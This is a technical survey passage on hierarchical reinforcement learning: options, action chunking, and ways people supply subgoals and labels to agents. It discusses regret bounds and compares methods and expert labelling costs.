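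Sutton and colleagues showed the effect in a small grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its two exits. In a planning test, the agent already knew what every move and option would do. After two rounds of updates, only cells near the goal had correct values if the agent used single moves, but every cell did if it used hallway options. Agents that had to learn by practice also reached the goal much sooner with the options, even on their first attempt.

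An agent can also speed up these updates by storing its experience and replaying it in reverse order, which can carry a reward back along a whole path at once. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, compared replay with options in a similar four-room grid. After 20 attempts, one agent used replay to learn options for reaching the doorways, while another replayed its experience of the whole task. Both improved by the same amount. Earlier studies had often used replay to create their options, so they may have credited the options with a benefit that came from replay.

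### When theory predicts a saving

Options reduce the number of decisions, but they can also make some places harder to reach. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, worked out how these effects balance for an agent with a fixed set of working options. They measured *regret*, the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. Suppose that the options are no more numerous than the primitive actions, have a limited length and still allow the best policy. Then the upper bound on regret with options, divided by the bound without them, is roughly

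(D_O √S + T_max) / (D √S) × √(n / T)

S is the number of states. D is the *diameter*, the average number of moves the agent needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, and D_O is the same quantity when the agent can use only options. T_max is the length of the longest option, and n is the number of options the agent chooses in T moves. Longer options lower the ratio by making n/T smaller, but they raise it if they increase D_O too much.

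In their example, an agent crosses a grid d cells wide with options that move up to m cells in one direction and can stop after any cell. The ratio is about (1 + 2m²/d) √(2/(m + 1)). On a grid 400 cells wide, options of up to 8 cells lower the bound by nearly 40%, while options of up to 30 cells raise it by about 40%. The best length grows with the square root of the grid's width. In Fruit and Lazaric's simulations, regret also fell at first and then rose as the options got longer.

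Being able to stop an option early matters a great deal. If every option had to move exactly m cells, no value of m would meet the condition for an improvement. The agent could be next to the cell it needed but have no sequence of options that reaches it.

Agents can also need less practice when parts of a task repeat. In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) analysed tasks that divide into parts, such as the floors of a building. If the agent knows the division in advance, their bound on regret replaces the total number of states with M√K, where M is the number of states in the largest part, including its exits, and K is the number of different kinds of part.

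A building with 20 floors of 500 states each has 10,000 states in all. If the floors follow only two plans, M√K is about 707, roughly a fourteenth of the total number of states. Regret in these bounds grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so the attempts needed for a given average performance fall by the square of that ratio, a factor of about 200. If all 20 floors are different, the factor is still 20, because the agent knows that a move can lead only to another place on the same floor or to an exit.

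This saving does not require longer action steps. The agent can choose every movement separately and still apply what it learned on one floor to another. Wen and colleagues use options to reduce the computation needed for planning. Having a set of options for each kind of floor greatly reduces this computation if the floors are small, repeated and connected by few exits.

### Exploration or easier learning?

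In these analyses, the agent is given its options or the structure of the task in advance. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied agents that learned both levels of a hierarchy through practice. A simulated four-legged robot had four tasks, including walking around a U-shaped corridor and pushing a block out of its way. In the most successful method, a high-level policy set a target position every ten steps, and a motor policy learned to reach it. Agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

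Nachum and colleagues then trained a non-hierarchical "shadow" agent on a mixture of its own experience (70%) and the hierarchical agent's (30%). When each update added up the rewards from several steps, the shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the corridor. This suggests that choosing target positions did little to make learning itself easier. Adding up rewards over several steps was not enough without the hierarchical agent's experience.

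Nachum and colleagues also gave non-hierarchical agents two new ways to explore. In one, control switched at random between an agent pursuing the task and another walking to random positions. In the other, it switched among five agents that were all learning the task. In both methods, each agent kept control for several steps at a time. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Most of the benefit of hierarchy therefore seems to have come from exploring in longer, more purposeful stretches, which a person can also encourage by choosing good subgoals. However, they tested only a few designs and did not test whether learned skills help with new tasks, where hierarchy might matter more.

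### Committing to several movements at once

The simplest longer action is a *chunk*, a fixed number of primitive actions that the agent chooses together and carries out without reacting to what happens in between. It is an option that stops after h steps and whose policy does not look at the state along the way. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, used chunks for simulated robot arms that first learned from recorded behaviour and then practised. In their method, Q-chunking, the agent estimates the value of an entire chunk:

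Q(s_t, a_t, …, a_{t+h−1}) ← r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{h−1} r_{t+h−1} + γ^h Q(s_{t+h}, next chunk)

Ordinary Q-learning can add up h rewards too, but it credits them all to the first action. Suppose a recording shows an arm reaching correctly for a cube and then fumbling for four steps. Ordinary Q-learning then gives the reach a low value, even if the current policy would no longer fumble. Q-chunking gives the low value to the whole sequence, including the fumble, so the same reach can still get a high value as part of another chunk.

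Li and colleagues tested three learning methods with and without chunks on 25 tasks. Two of the methods, FQL and IFQL, already existed, and best-of-N sampling was their own baseline. These are the average success rates after a million training steps on recordings and another million with practice:

| Learning method | Single actions, one-step updates | Single actions, multi-step updates | Chunks |
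|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | 63% | 50% | 86% |
| FQL | 58% | 57% | 86% |
| IFQL | 47% | 44% | 59% |

The gap was widest on the four-cube tasks, where best-of-N sampling reached 73% with chunks, 12% with one-step updates and 0% with multi-step updates. Early in practice, the arm also paused less and covered more space with chunks, which fits Nachum and colleagues' findings about exploration.

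Chunks did not help every learner. All three methods in the table keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour. Best-of-N sampling, for example, draws several chunks from a model of the recordings and picks the one with the highest estimated value. When Li and colleagues gave chunks to a learner that was not kept close to the recordings, its average success fell from 67% to 61%, and from 41% to 11% on the tasks with three cubes. *SEAR* (2026) also reports unsatisfying results from simply adding chunks to a policy. Much of the benefit may depend on having sensible sequences to choose from, because grouping random movements into chunks does not make them less random.

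On the three-cube tasks, performance improved as chunks grew from one action to ten. With chunks of 25 actions, the agent learned faster at first but ended up performing worse, and with chunks of 50 it never succeeded. Li and colleagues suspect that the longest chunks either prevent the arm from reacting in time or are too hard for the network to predict.

Recordings of a person who was watching and reacting can also make a chunk's estimated value too high. Suppose the person moves the gripper left because a cube has just slipped left. The recorded sequence succeeds, but an agent that repeats it without looking will miss whenever the cube slips the other way. Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, proved that the error stays small if replaying the recorded actions without looking would lead to nearly the same results as in the recordings. Their agent estimates values over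 long chunks, so that later rewards quickly inform the estimates for earlier steps, but its policy chooses only the first part of a chunk before looking again. This did better than every method they compared it with on six of the hardest environments in a standard set of simulated tasks, though the agent learned only from recordings, without any practice.

### Good options at the wrong time

Even correct options can slow learning. In one experiment, Jong and colleagues gave an agent four perfect options from the start, one for walking to each doorway from anywhere in the grid. The goal was inside a room, at least five moves from any doorway. The agent learned much more slowly than one with no options.

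Before its first reward, the agent chose at random among four moves and about four options, and every option took it back to a doorway. Only about one in 32 random sequences of five choices contains no option, and most of those do not reach the goal. In effect, the options kept undoing the agent's progress. Sutton and colleagues' agents may have avoided this partly because they had only two options in each room.

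Introducing the same options later helped. When Jong and colleagues waited until after 20 attempts, the agent had already learned something about where the goal was, and it quickly reached the best policy. Making the options unavailable in the goal's room also helped. Both remedies require some knowledge of the task, either from practice or from a person.

Another remedy, starting with high estimates for every untried choice, removed both the harm and the benefit. Such an agent explores systematically, because it has to try each choice to find out that it is worse than expected. Even when Jong and colleagues gave it a perfect option for walking straight to the goal, it learned no faster than ordinary Q-learning, because it still had to test all the single moves. Options saved practice reliably only when they *replaced* the moves outside the goal's room, which left the agent with far fewer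 places where it had to make a choice.

### When the best behaviour is out of reach

Replacing moves with options can rule out the best behaviour. When Sutton and colleagues placed the goal in the middle of a room, an agent with only hallway options could never walk straight to it. It sometimes reached the goal by chance while moving between hallways. It was faster than ordinary Q-learning at first but worse in the long run.

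Fruit and Lazaric's analysis includes this loss as a separate term:

T (ρ* − ρ*_O)

Here ρ* is the average reward per move under the best policy, and ρ*_O is the average under the best policy that the options allow. If the best policy earns 1 point per 100 moves and the options allow only 0.95, the agent loses 50 points every 100,000 moves. The other part of the regret grows ever more slowly as the agent learns, so this loss eventually outweighs any reduction in the practice needed.

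Keeping the single moves available avoids the loss, but then the agent has more to explore. Sutton and colleagues reduce the loss by interrupting an option whenever another choice has a higher value. The agent can then leave a route to a doorway as soon as a better choice appears. But interruption cannot add a movement that none of the available options contains.

### A moving target

Learning both levels at once creates a different difficulty. Suppose the office robot tries "go to the elevator" while its motor policy still steers into walls. The high-level policy learns to avoid the elevator and take the stairs. A week later the robot can steer, but it still rates the elevator poorly because of the old crashes. The earlier experience is misleading because the same high-level choice now has different results, a problem researchers call *non-stationarity*.

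One solution to non-stationarity is to train the motor policy first and then freeze it, but the movements then can't improve further. Q-chunking avoids the problem because a single policy outputs the movements directly. Non-stationarity is not always the main obstacle, though. Jong and colleagues' agent also learned slowly when it had to learn its doorway options during the task, but they attributed this to the options drawing the agent towards the doorways, which slowed learning even when the options were perfect from the start.

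Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, identified two conditions that make it possible to learn both levels together with a guarantee. Each skill has its own reward, such as 1 for reaching the right door. Any version of the skill that earns nearly as much of this reward as the best version must also:

- end in nearly the same places, with nearly the same probabilities;
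- collect nearly the same amount of the reward for the whole task.

As the skills improve, the high-level policy's estimates then become more accurate too. A skill that earns 1 for leaving by the north door and 0.99 for leaving by the south door breaks the first condition, because the robot can score almost perfectly and still end up on the wrong side of the building. A skill that sometimes fails through bad luck also breaks it if the robot can then wander off without further penalty. In every example that Jonsson and colleagues know to meet both conditions, the best version of each skill always ends in one particular state.

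Under these conditions, and with the same rules of movement in every room, they derived an upper bound on the number of attempts needed. For tasks with a single reward at the goal, this bound is lower than that of a comparable non-hierarchical method by a factor equal to the number of rooms. When rewards are more frequent, the hierarchical bound is lower only if the number of rooms exceeds the square of the number of moves allowed in each skill. The two methods also have different targets, since the best policy that the skills allow is usually not the best policy overall.

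Jonsson and colleagues tested both methods on grids of small rooms with a reward only at the goal. The number of attempts the hierarchical method needed to confirm a good policy grew with the square root of the number of rooms, up to 324 rooms. The other method became too slow to run beyond 100 rooms. With only a few rooms, the hierarchical method took longer to confirm that its policy was good, even though it found that policy in fewer attempts.

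## How can a person teach the plan and leave the movements to the agent?

The doorway options in Jong and colleagues' grid worked perfectly but slowed the agent down, because it kept using them when the goal was in the middle of a room. A person looking at the grid would see the problem. People often know which subgoals matter, and in what order, even when they could not steer a robot themselves. They can supply the plan while the agent practises the movements, as long as the agent can work out what each subgoal means and when it has reached one.

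### Buttons for a taxi and for Pac-Man

*Learning Options through Human Interaction* (Subramanian, Isbell and Thomaz, 2011) tested whether people divide tasks in a way that an agent can use. Ten volunteers each played Pac-Man or Taxi, a game in which a taxi on a small grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Each volunteer then proposed a few new buttons that would make winning easier and faster. All five Pac-Man players wanted buttons for going to the closest food, avoiding ghosts and going to the nearest power pellet. Three of the five Taxi players wanted a "go to passenger and pickup" button.

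Each of these buttons is an option, and six of the volunteers later taught some of them. They answered yes-or-no questions about which features of the game, such as the passenger's location, mattered to a button, and then demonstrated the option from random starting points. The program learned the option's policy, starting condition and stopping rule from these demonstrations. About 40 demonstrations were enough for acceptable accuracy, and teaching took no more than 15 to 20 minutes on average.

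Subramanian and colleagues compared these options with ones from an algorithm that looks for *bottlenecks*, which are states the agent passes through on many different tasks. In Taxi, the algorithm produced nine options, including a separate one for each place where a passenger might wait. People needed only two, because "go to passenger" applies wherever the passenger is. In Pac-Man, planning with the human options took 60 seconds and produced a policy that scored 1,790 points. Planning took 120 seconds with the automatic options, for a score of 1,442, and 600 seconds with single moves, for a score of 1,890. The human options scored slightly lower than single moves, which can happen when options rule out the best behaviour.

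Pac-Man's options also rarely ran to completion, because the agent had to abandon the food when a ghost came near. The "avoid ghost" option has no natural end. The volunteers demonstrated every movement, so they did not really leave the movements to the agent.

People can also name subgoals without demonstrating anything. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), participants picked subgoals in a four-room grid and tended to choose the hallways, much as Sutton and colleagues had. An agent that received extra reward based on these choices needed fewer steps in almost all episodes than one with random subgoals or none. A robot arm's states are harder to point at than places in a grid, so *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021) had participants type their subgoals for a pick-and-place task, which leaves the problem of connecting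 the words to what the robot observes.

### Names without explanations

In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) left the agent to work out which movements accomplish each step of a plan. The plan is a *policy sketch*, an ordered list of subtask names. In their crafting game, the sketches for making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood" and then name a place to take it. The agent receives no definition of "get wood" and no reward for doing it. The name is an arbitrary symbol to the agent, which would learn just as well if "X7" replaced it in every sketch.

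Each name b has its own small policy π_b, which can choose any ordinary move or a special STOP action. When it chooses STOP, the policy for the next name in the sketch takes over. After a batch of attempts, the agent adjusts the parameters θ_b of each policy:

θ_b ← θ_b + α · average of [∇ log π_b(a | s) · (q − c_τ(s))]

Here q is the discounted reward that followed action a, c_τ(s) is the reward the agent expected from state s in task τ, and α sets the size of the adjustment. An action becomes more probable if it was followed by more reward than expected. The expected reward depends on the task because the same piece of behaviour can lead to more reward in one task than in another.

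The names acquire meaning because tasks share them. If the "get wood" policy learned something useful only for making planks, training on sticks would push it back toward fetching wood, which helps with both.

When a task has four or five subtasks, an agent acting at random almost never reaches a reward. Andreas and colleagues therefore started with the shortest sketches and introduced longer ones only when the agent was doing well on all the current tasks. By then it had working policies for many of the subtasks named in the longer sketches.

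In the crafting game, the agent completed 89% of tasks. An agent that learned its own options without sketches completed 47%, and a single network that took the whole sketch as input completed 49%. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving each name its own policy. Andreas and colleagues then tested two tasks left out of training, each four subtasks long. Given the new sketches, the agent completed 77% without further practice, compared with 1% for the single network. Without a sketch, the agent had to find the order of subtasks by trial and error, and it reached 76%.

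These results suggest that the policies mostly learned what their names imply, though nothing in the training requires it. The "get wood" policy could stop one step short of the tree and leave the wood for the next policy to collect, as long as this worked in every task that used the name. The sketch also fixes the order of the policies during training, even if a better order exists. In a maze with locked doors, the sketches always gave a workable route, but sometimes not the shortest.

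### Landmarks shown by example

To make a subgoal definite, a person can show the agent what it looks like. In *Illustrated Landmark Graphs for Long-Horizon Policy Learning* (Watson, Krishna and colleagues, 2025), the teacher draws a graph of *landmarks*, which are sets of states on the way to the goal, and illustrates each with a few example observations. For stacking two blocks, the landmarks might be "holding block A" and "A on top of B". The teacher can position the gripper around the block and record the robot's sensor readings, without demonstrating how to get there.

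The ILG-Learn method trains a separate policy for each connection in the graph. The agent learns to predict how likely an action is to lead soon to something like the teacher's examples, and prefers actions with high predictions. After every 100,000 steps of practice, it makes 30 attempts, and the teacher says whether each one reached the landmark. The agent uses these answers to estimate p, the probability of success, for each path through the graph. It gives each path a weight of −log p and looks for the path with the lowest weight. If it can grasp block A in 90% of attempts and then stack it in 80% of those, the whole path succeeds 72% of the time.

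Before practising stacking, the agent runs the grasping policy it has learned, so it starts from the grasps it actually achieves. This avoids behaviour cloning's problem with unfamiliar states.

ILG-Learn stacked A on B in 97.5% of trials, using ten examples per landmark. The same kind of learner without the intermediate landmark succeeded in 39%, even with 1,000 examples of the finished stack. Cloning 1,000 full demonstrations succeeded in 28%. A hierarchical agent with hand-written rewards for approaching each landmark succeeded in less than 2%, though Watson and colleagues say more careful rewards might have helped.

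The graph can also let the agent choose between paths. In one test, the robot's camera faced outward from the arm's side of the table, so block A hid block B. When the graph allowed the agent to stack the blocks in either order, it learned to pick up A first and succeeded 95% of the time. Success fell to 15% when the graph required it to start with B, although a teacher could reasonably have drawn only that path.

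The spacing of landmarks also matters. In a large maze, the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time with closely spaced landmarks but never succeeded with too few. Having too many is less harmful. In a smaller maze, the agent needed about seven times as much practice with a fine graph as with a coarse one, but it still learned the task. Watson and colleagues therefore advise teachers to err on the side of more landmarks. They did not measure how hard people find this, because their experiments used a script as the teacher, and it answered every question correctly.

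### Choosing between subgoals

Drawing a graph requires the person to think of the subgoals in advance. In Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *MENTOR*, the agent proposes them and a person only compares them. The comparisons train a reward model r, which is meant to give higher scores to subgoals that people prefer. For subgoals g₁ and g₂, the model's predicted probability that the person chooses g₁ is

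exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two subgoals have scores of 1 and 0, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the person's choices, and the high-level policy then learns to propose subgoals with high scores.

A person may well prefer whichever subgoal is closest to the final goal. An agent that has barely learned to move can't reach it, so the comparison is of little use. MENTOR therefore limits how far away a subgoal may be. The high-level policy maximises

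r − α · max(d − k, 0)

where d is the estimated distance to the subgoal, k is the current limit and α sets the size of the penalty for exceeding it. The agent estimates d from the number of steps it took between states in its own attempts, and assigns the maximum distance to subgoals it failed to reach. When the motor policy reliably reaches the proposed subgoals, k increases. When it often fails, k decreases. This also eases the problem of non-stationarity, because the high-level policy mostly chooses among subgoals that the motor policy can already reach or nearly reach.

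Measured distance is important in Zhou and colleagues' four-room task. The goal is in the room directly above the starting room, but no door connects the two, so the agent has to go around through the other rooms. Without any comparisons, the agent took an average of 3,522 episodes to learn the task reliably. With ten comparisons every 100 episodes, about 180 in total, it took 1,820. At the highest rate tested, 50 comparisons every 25 episodes, it took 1,406 episodes and roughly 2,800 comparisons. Compared with the ten-comparison rate, that is 23% fewer episodes but about 15 times as many comparisons.

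Most of these labels came from a script. In the four-room task, the script scored subgoals with a formula that already encoded the correct route from room to room, so its labels contained much of the plan. Human labels disagreed with the script's 10% to 20% of the time. An agent trained on human labels learned about as fast as one trained on the script's, but Zhou and colleagues ran that test only once per task.

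### Separate rewards for order and manner

A plan can also include preferences about how to do the task. Someone might want a kitchen robot to alternate between carrying apples and eggs to the sink, and to keep away from a stool while fetching or carrying an egg. The first preference concerns the order of subtasks, and the second concerns movement during only some of them.

An ordinary reward depends on the current state and action, and in this kitchen the state does not record which object the robot delivered last. No such reward can therefore express the alternation. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, used two rewards instead:

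r_H(o⁻, s, o) for choosing option o in state s after option o⁻

r_L(s, o, a) for taking action a in state s while carrying out option o

The designer can use r_H to reward a change of object and r_L to penalise closeness to the stool only when the current option involves an egg. Adding the last delivery to the state would also let the designer reward a change of object, but someone would have to anticipate every such need.

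In L2HR, a person describes the wanted behaviour in words, and the language model GPT-4o writes code for two rewards, one for which subtask the agent chooses next and one for how it performs that subtask. The program discards code that does not run or that refers to information the agent lacks. It adds the remaining rewards to existing ones for completing the subtasks and the whole task, trains the agent, and keeps only policies that can still complete the task. The designers supply the subtasks and the rewards for completing them, so the person's description does not create new subtasks.

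Qian and colleagues compared L2HR with a single reward that GPT-4o wrote from the same wishes. Among policies that completed the task, these percentages matched the description as well as possible while also earning the full task reward:

| Simulated task | Request about order | Single reward | Two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Deliver all supplies of one type before switching | 12.5% | 69% |
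| Apples and eggs | Alternate between the two | 0% | 62.5% |
| Salad | Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10% | 93% |

The salad result is the most informative because a single reward could in principle express the chopping order, but its code has to infer from coordinates which vegetable the agent is chopping. Only one candidate got this right. With options, the code can refer directly to "chop onion". On apples and eggs, the single reward made the robot worse at avoiding the stool than no extra reward did. GPT-4o had applied the penalty only when the robot picked up or put down an egg, but it should also have applied on the way there.

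L2HR had some advantage in the comparison because its prompts separated the requests about order from those about movement, while the single-reward prompts combined them. Thirty people who did not know which method had produced which behaviour also rated videos from the rescue and salad tasks. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave L2HR 4.5 for chopping order and the single reward 1.7. They rated the two methods about equally on avoiding hazards in the rescue task, a goal that an ordinary reward can express.

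### Advice that the agent learns to do without

All these methods give the agent a plan, or a way to judge one, that it keeps using after training. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2021) uses high-level guidance only during training. The agent first learns to understand advice, then uses it to learn new tasks, and finally acts without it.

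In the first phase, *grounding*, the agent practises simple tasks with a policy

q(a | s, τ, c)

where τ is the task and c is the coach's current advice, such as "head north-west". It receives a reward for following the advice, which is much easier to learn than a whole task. More abstract advice is harder to ground this way. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", made little progress when its advice was the coordinates of a *waypoint*, a place along the route.

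Watkins and colleagues solved this by teaching the agent the harder kind of advice through a kind it already understood. The agent learned far more easily from a waypoint's position relative to itself than from the waypoint's map coordinates, although it could have calculated either from the other. The coach therefore guides the ant with relative positions, and the program records the movements together with the waypoints' map coordinates. A new policy then learns to imitate those movements with only the coordinates as advice.

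In the second phase, the coach guides the agent through a new task with a few waypoints. The agent then clones its own successful behaviour into a policy π(a | s, τ), which has no input for advice. The coach has in effect produced demonstrations without steering every step. These are the success rates of the final policies on some of the mazes, at the same cut-off in training:

| Maze | Taught with a direction at every step | Taught with relative waypoints | Cloned from demonstrations | Trained on reward |
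|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 6×6 | 90% | 99% | 87% | 27% |
| Point, 10×10 | 69% | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| Ant, 3×3 | 25% | 80% | not available | 0% |
| Ant, 7×10 | 0% | 0% | not available | 0% |

In the point mazes, the agent is a dot that can move in any direction. Across four of these mazes, the best form of advice needed about an eighth as much supervision as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as much as reinforcement learning, even counting the supervision used for grounding. Grounding takes a lot of supervision, and it took about four new mazes for the savings to make up for it. For the ant, it may take many more.

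These savings depend on Watkins and colleagues counting each piece of advice, each demonstrated action and each reward as one unit. That is reasonable if a person has to judge every step, but a programmer can often write a reward function once and let the agent practise overnight. With enough training, reinforcement learning also did better, reaching near-perfect success on the two smaller ant mazes while the advised agents levelled off.

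In a third environment, a grid world with doors, keys and balls, higher-level advice helped less consistently. With spoken-style subgoals such as "open the blue door", the agent succeeded 53% of the time on one task, compared with 31% for step-by-step advice, but on another it succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 44%. It sometimes misunderstood the subgoals. When Berkeley researchers coached agents in this world for 30 minutes, the agents did slightly worse on average than those trained on 30 minutes of arrow-key demonstrations. In the ant maze, where people can't give demonstrations, half an hour of coaching worked about as well as a scripted reward that used 3,000 more units of supervision. Only two or three people took part in each condition.

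A longer version of the paper, *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2022), also measured how much practice the agent needed. The agent needed no more practice with step-by-step advice than with higher-level advice, and sometimes less, because step-by-step advice is easier to interpret. Waypoints therefore reduced the coach's effort but not the agent's practice. The paper suggests giving subgoals for the easy parts of a task and step-by-step directions when the agent gets stuck.

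In another variant, the agent acts alone and the coach adds waypoints to the recording afterwards, much as Le and colleagues did with subgoal labels. The advice-following policy then fills in the individual actions. This worked at least as well as live coaching in the mazes, but less well in the grid world.

### How does the agent know that it has reached a subgoal?

Besides having defined subgoals, the robot must correctly detect when it has achieved each one. If it mistakenly detects that it has grasped a block, it will carry an empty gripper to the tower and begin stacking.

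| Method | Who defines the subgoals | What ends the pursuit of a subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Taught options | The person names and demonstrates them | A stopping rule learned from the demonstrations |
| Policy sketches | The person names and orders them, and the agent works out what they mean | A STOP action that the agent learns |
| ILG-Learn | The person draws a graph and gives examples | A fixed number of steps, with the teacher checking the result during training |
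| MENTOR | The agent proposes them and the person compares them | Coming within a set distance of the subgoal |
| L2HR | The designers supply them, and the person describes the order and manner | The option's own stopping rule |
| Advice distillation | The coach gives them during training | The coach's next piece of advice, and after training there are no subgoals |

MENTOR's test is the simplest, but it works only when a subgoal is a position that the agent can measure. ILG-Learn can handle anything the teacher can recognise, but it asks the teacher questions frequently. In the experiment with the hidden block, the teacher answered about 360 questions per run. Watson and colleagues tried to replace the teacher with a classifier, but even with hundreds of labelled successes, often no threshold reliably separated success from failure. Luo and colleagues' classifier worked well on physical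 robots, but it only had to recognise the end of one short task.

Language models can take over some of this work. In *LEACL* (2026), a language model divides a robot's task into subtasks and defines each with true-or-false statements from a list the designers provide. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that a language model may detect success reliably but is poor at scoring how good an intermediate state is. It makes finer distinctions when asked to compare pairs of states, as people do in MENTOR. When subgoals are expressed in words, a person can also read and correct the plan, including by speaking to the robot as it works. But according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the robot still needs feedback from its surroundings to detect when the result does not match the words.

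The two-legged robot in *PGX* (2026) keeps track of the plan in a separate program and changes skills when it detects a physical event, rather than relying on a model's judgement. This suits subtasks with a clear physical result, but someone still has to decide which event marks the end of each one.

Demonstrations can supply the boundaries between subtasks instead. *GORDON* (2026) learns a reward for progress through a whole task from demonstrations without subtask labels, and uses that reward to find places to divide the task. It succeeded 74% of the time on four long manipulation tasks, 35 percentage points more than RoboHorizon, the method it was compared with. The person doesn't have to name subgoals, but has to show the entire task. In *ReinforceGen* (2025), a person still lists the stages and the object that each one concerns, and the robot learns where to start each skill, how to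 move and when to stop.

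## How much expert effort does labelling subgoals save?

Watkins and colleagues counted each waypoint, demonstrated action and reward as one unit of supervision. A more careful comparison would weight each kind of help by the effort it takes. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) does this, and works out when an expert who labels subgoals has less work to do than one who labels only movements.

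Their agent has a high-level policy that picks subgoals and a separate motor policy for each subgoal. An attempt at the task contains up to H_HI subgoals with up to H_LO movements each, so up to H_HI · H_LO movements in all. The expert can answer five kinds of query about an attempt:

| Query | The expert's answer | Cost | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the subgoals | A good subgoal at each point where the agent chose one | C_HI | H_HI |
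| Label one subtask's movements | A good movement at each state, given the subgoal | C_LO | H_LO |
| Label every movement | A good movement at each state of the whole attempt | C_FULL | H_HI · H_LO |
| Inspect one subtask | Pass or fail | C_inspect | 1 |
| Inspect the whole attempt | Pass or fail | C_check | 1 |

The sizes in the last column assume that each label takes one unit of effort. An inspection also takes one unit, because the expert checks only the final state. It is much easier to see that a robot has reached the elevator than to mark the right movement at every point on the way there.

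### Labels only where something went wrong

In ordinary DAgger, the expert labels every state that the learner reaches. Le and colleagues' version, *hierarchically guided DAgger* or hg-DAgger, uses the cheap queries to decide where the expensive ones are worthwhile. (Despite the name, it is a different method from HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over the controls.) It works as follows:

1. The learner clones a few demonstrations in which the expert also names each subgoal.
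2. It attempts the task, and the expert inspects the result. If the attempt passes, the expert does nothing more.
3. If the attempt fails, the expert labels all its subgoals.
4. The expert then goes through the subtasks in order. If the agent chose the wrong subgoal, the review stops there. If it chose the right one, the expert inspects the subtask.
5. At the first subtask that fails inspection, the expert labels the movements, and the review stops.
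6. The learner retrains the high-level policy on the subgoal labels and the motor policies on the movement labels.

Suppose the office robot reaches the elevator, gets out in the basement and wanders around looking for the front door. The expert labels the movements of the elevator ride and ignores the wandering. If the robot had taken the stairs instead, the expert would correct that choice and label no movements, because the robot doesn't need to practise stairs when it should take the elevator.

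Stopping at the first mistake saves effort and keeps the training data relevant, since a competent robot would never be in the basement. *RaC* (2025) makes a similar argument for ending a physical robot's attempt once a person has intervened. If the attempt continued, later subtasks would start from situations that the robot and the person had produced together, which can differ from the ones the robot reaches alone.

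### Counting mistakes

To find an upper limit on the expert's total effort, Le and colleagues analysed a simple learner called the *halving algorithm*. It starts with a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. At each decision it follows the majority of the remaining candidates, and after a mistake it removes every candidate that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half the list, so a list of 2^30 policies, about a billion, allows at most 30 mistakes.

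Let M be the number of candidate high-level policies, P the number of candidate motor policies for each subgoal, G the number of subgoals available, and G* the number that the expert ever uses. Over T attempts, the expert cost of hg-DAgger is at most

T · C_check + (log₂ M + G* log₂ P) · (C_HI + H_HI · C_inspect) + G* log₂ P · C_LO

The comparison is with a "flat" DAgger learner, which has no subgoals. The expert inspects its attempts too, and labels every movement of those that fail. Its cost is at most

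T · C_check + (log₂ M + G log₂ P) · C_FULL

The logarithms give the number of mistakes a learner could make. After any mistake, hg-DAgger's expert labels the subgoals and inspects the subtasks, but labels movements only if a motor policy caused the mistake. The flat learner's expert labels the entire attempt after every mistake.

For example, suppose M = 2^20, P = 2^30, and the expert repeatedly uses four subgoals in attempts of ten subtasks with ten movements each. Either learner can make up to 20 + 4 × 30 = 140 mistakes. Excluding inspections of whole attempts, the limit on expert effort is 140 × 100 = 14,000 units for the flat learner and 140 × 20 + 120 × 10 = 4,000 units for hg-DAgger.

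### When the saving disappears

Without the inspections of whole attempts, the first limit divided by the second is never more than

(C_HI + H_HI · C_inspect + C_LO) / C_FULL

With the sizes in the table of queries, this simplifies to 2/H_LO + 1/H_HI. The result depends heavily on how the subgoals divide the task:

| Subgoals per attempt | Movements per subgoal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
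| 30 | 30 | 90/900 = 0.10 |
| 5 | 20 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| 1 | 100 | 102/100 = 1.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 201/100 = 2.01 |

If every movement is its own subgoal, the expert labels each one as a subgoal, inspects it, and may then have to label it again as a movement. If the whole task is a single subgoal, the expert still labels almost everything. The ratio can fall below 1 only if there is more than one subgoal and each takes more than two movements.

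Le and colleagues describe the saving for an even split as a factor of √(H_HI · H_LO), which would be 10 for an attempt of 100 movements. This formula describes how the saving grows with task length. With the effort values used here, the actual factor is 10/3, because the expert's effort has three parts of ten units each.

A low ratio doesn't guarantee a saving either, because it compares two upper limits, and the flat learner might make far fewer mistakes than its limit allows.

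### What the ratio leaves out

The largest omission is monitoring, because both learners need someone to inspect every attempt, including the successful ones. In the example above, inspecting 10,000 attempts at one unit each would raise the two limits to 14,000 and 24,000, reducing the saving from 71% to 42%. If the expert had to watch each attempt from start to finish, monitoring could easily take more effort than all the labelling.

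An agent can reduce this effort by deciding when to request help. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), a simulated car requested help only near traffic cones and a roadblock, and drove by itself where the road was clear. A competing method, Thrifty-DAgger, requested help along the whole row of obstacles, including in many states the car had already met often. Requesting help selectively reduces both the number of labels the expert must give and the need to watch the agent.

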